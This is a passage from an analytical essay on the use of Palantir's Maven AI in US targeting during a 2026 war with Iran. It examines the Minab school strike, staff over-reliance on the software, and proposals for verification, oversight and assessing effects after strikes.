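Three decisions led to this result. Political leaders decided to go to war and set its aims. They and their commanders decided to pursue those aims largely from the air. CENTCOM then decided which buildings, ships and launchers to strike, and this is the only one of the three decisions for which there is good public evidence that AI was used. Nothing published suggests that anyone used Maven to assess whether the strikes would change Iran's will to fight. Such an assessment would have been unreliable anyway, because will is so hard to measure.

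Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed "yet again" in Iran, even with help from AI. If he is right, the main error was a mistaken theory of how bombing produces results. That theory is much older than Maven, and producing target lists faster can't correct it. A staff with paper maps and the same war aims would probably have struck fewer targets a day and could have ended up in the same standoff over the strait.

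The AI critic Gary Marcus blames the technology more directly in his blog post *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*. He calls the post a "hot take" and starts from a diplomat's remark that the United States underestimated Iran's resilience and presumably used AI in its strategy. Marcus argues that generative AI would do badly at strategy because it lacks a robust model of the world, copes poorly with new situations, and flatters its users. These reasons matter to anyone considering generative AI for war planning, but they can help explain this war only if the United States did use AI in its strategy, and the diplomat was presuming that it did.

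AI could still have affected the larger decisions indirectly. A president who hears that his forces can hit a thousand targets in a day may find war more attractive than one who hears that they need a week. A count of targets struck that rises daily may also make it easier to put off asking whether the plan is working. Feldstein's comment suggests this kind of influence, which is plausible. To test it, historians would need the briefings that leaders received before 28 February, especially any forecast of how long Iran would go on fighting and its basis. If the briefings contained long lists of targets but no such forecast, Feldstein's explanation would look much stronger.

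### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Reports differ on how many people died. Early reports, such as GhanaWeb's, gave more than 170. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and the Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.

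The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Anyone who looked at recent images could have seen signs that the building was a school.

Most of the other details come from officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They said the military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff then loaded the site into Maven with the old label. CENTCOM had made the Guard's navy a high priority, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

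If this account is correct, the software ranked the target properly, but from a false description. An officer who checked the recommendation against the record would have found that they matched. The officer would have had to doubt the record and look at a recent picture to find the error. The problem resembles the one with polished orders at Fort Polk, except that here a machine did not generate the false information.

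The officials also said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody seems to know why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame, which is compatible with the officials' account. The staff's mistake appears to go beyond ordinary automation bias, because they relied on a check that Maven had never performed. A plain list of what Maven did not check might have helped them, but a better algorithm for ranking targets would not have.

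Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of those who remained reviewed the Minab site. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first blow left everyone else less time. The Los Angeles Times says a civilian-harm review might not have caught the error either.

It is therefore uncertain how much AI contributed to the mistake. The false record was years old, and a staff working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up this type of error if it merely copies what the military already does. More strikes also lead to more errors, even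 if the staff is no more careless. If one record in a thousand wrongly describes a civilian building and nobody catches it, a thousand strikes will hit one such building and 13,000 will hit thirteen.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher judgement in September. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission based its finding about Minab on the American failure to verify the target, so the finding doesn't depend on how much AI contributed.

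The Pentagon had still not published its own inquiry when Newsweek's article appeared on 26 November. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said it was still under way. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections on 3 November. Until the Pentagon publishes it, outsiders cannot check what the anonymous officials said about Maven, or whether they stressed the software's part to protect themselves or their colleagues.

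A second reported error apparently came from the software rather than from old records, as at Minab. In September CNN reported that intelligence produced by AI had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the mistake only after forces had begun moving to compel an inspection. Wattan, a Palestinian news agency, relays this from Newsweek's article.

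### Proposed changes

Palantir has already changed Maven. According to a person familiar with the work, the software now rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies and anything that should rule the target out. It has reportedly caught some anomalies. Some officers thought Maven was already doing this check in February. The check should help when records contradict each other, but it will help less when every record repeats the same mistake, unless the software also analyzes new images.

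An article in War on the Rocks proposes a larger role for AI in oversight. One program would challenge another's recommendations, testing each target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while the staff works. The article draws on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser assesses whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser assesses whether it should. In its hypothetical example, a commander who is a lawful target is also in secret contact with people exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would end the talks. A program could flag the talks if someone had given it that information, but a person would still have to decide how much the talks mattered. The article also proposes that every recommendation leave a record that investigators can follow, as they did after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

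Joseph Chapa, who studies applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, offers another proposal: train personnel in the limits of these systems and have institutions set standards for verifying what they produce. He also points out that armed forces adopt the systems to decide faster, while verification slows them down. A commander could partly address this by allowing more time to verify less urgent targets. Strikes on most buildings from a list prepared over months can be delayed another hour while someone looks at a recent photograph, but a strike on a launcher on a lorry often can't.

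Congress has concentrated on disclosure. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the Minab report within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, so it could meet that deadline and still keep the report for another year. A fixed calendar date would be harder to evade.

Lewis proposes assessing effects after strikes. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Without such checks, he says, an armed force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

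CENTCOM did assess its strikes in one sense, since Maven could use damage reports to draw up the next target list. But a damage report records whether a missile destroyed a boat shed, not whether anyone nearby died or whether more tankers sailed the following week. A system that receives only damage reports can keep proposing sheds for as long as it can find them, so someone like Cooper has to notice when destroying them is no longer useful.

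An assessment of effects would have to start before the bombing. Before the July strikes, for example, CENTCOM could have recorded how many ships a day it expected to pass through the strait after two weeks, and what number would lead it to stop the strikes. The result would still need interpretation, because traffic might recover because of the Omani talks rather than the bombing. A team that had no part in choosing the targets should compare the forecast with actual traffic, and it could use commercial shipping records, which neither CENTCOM nor Palantir compiles.
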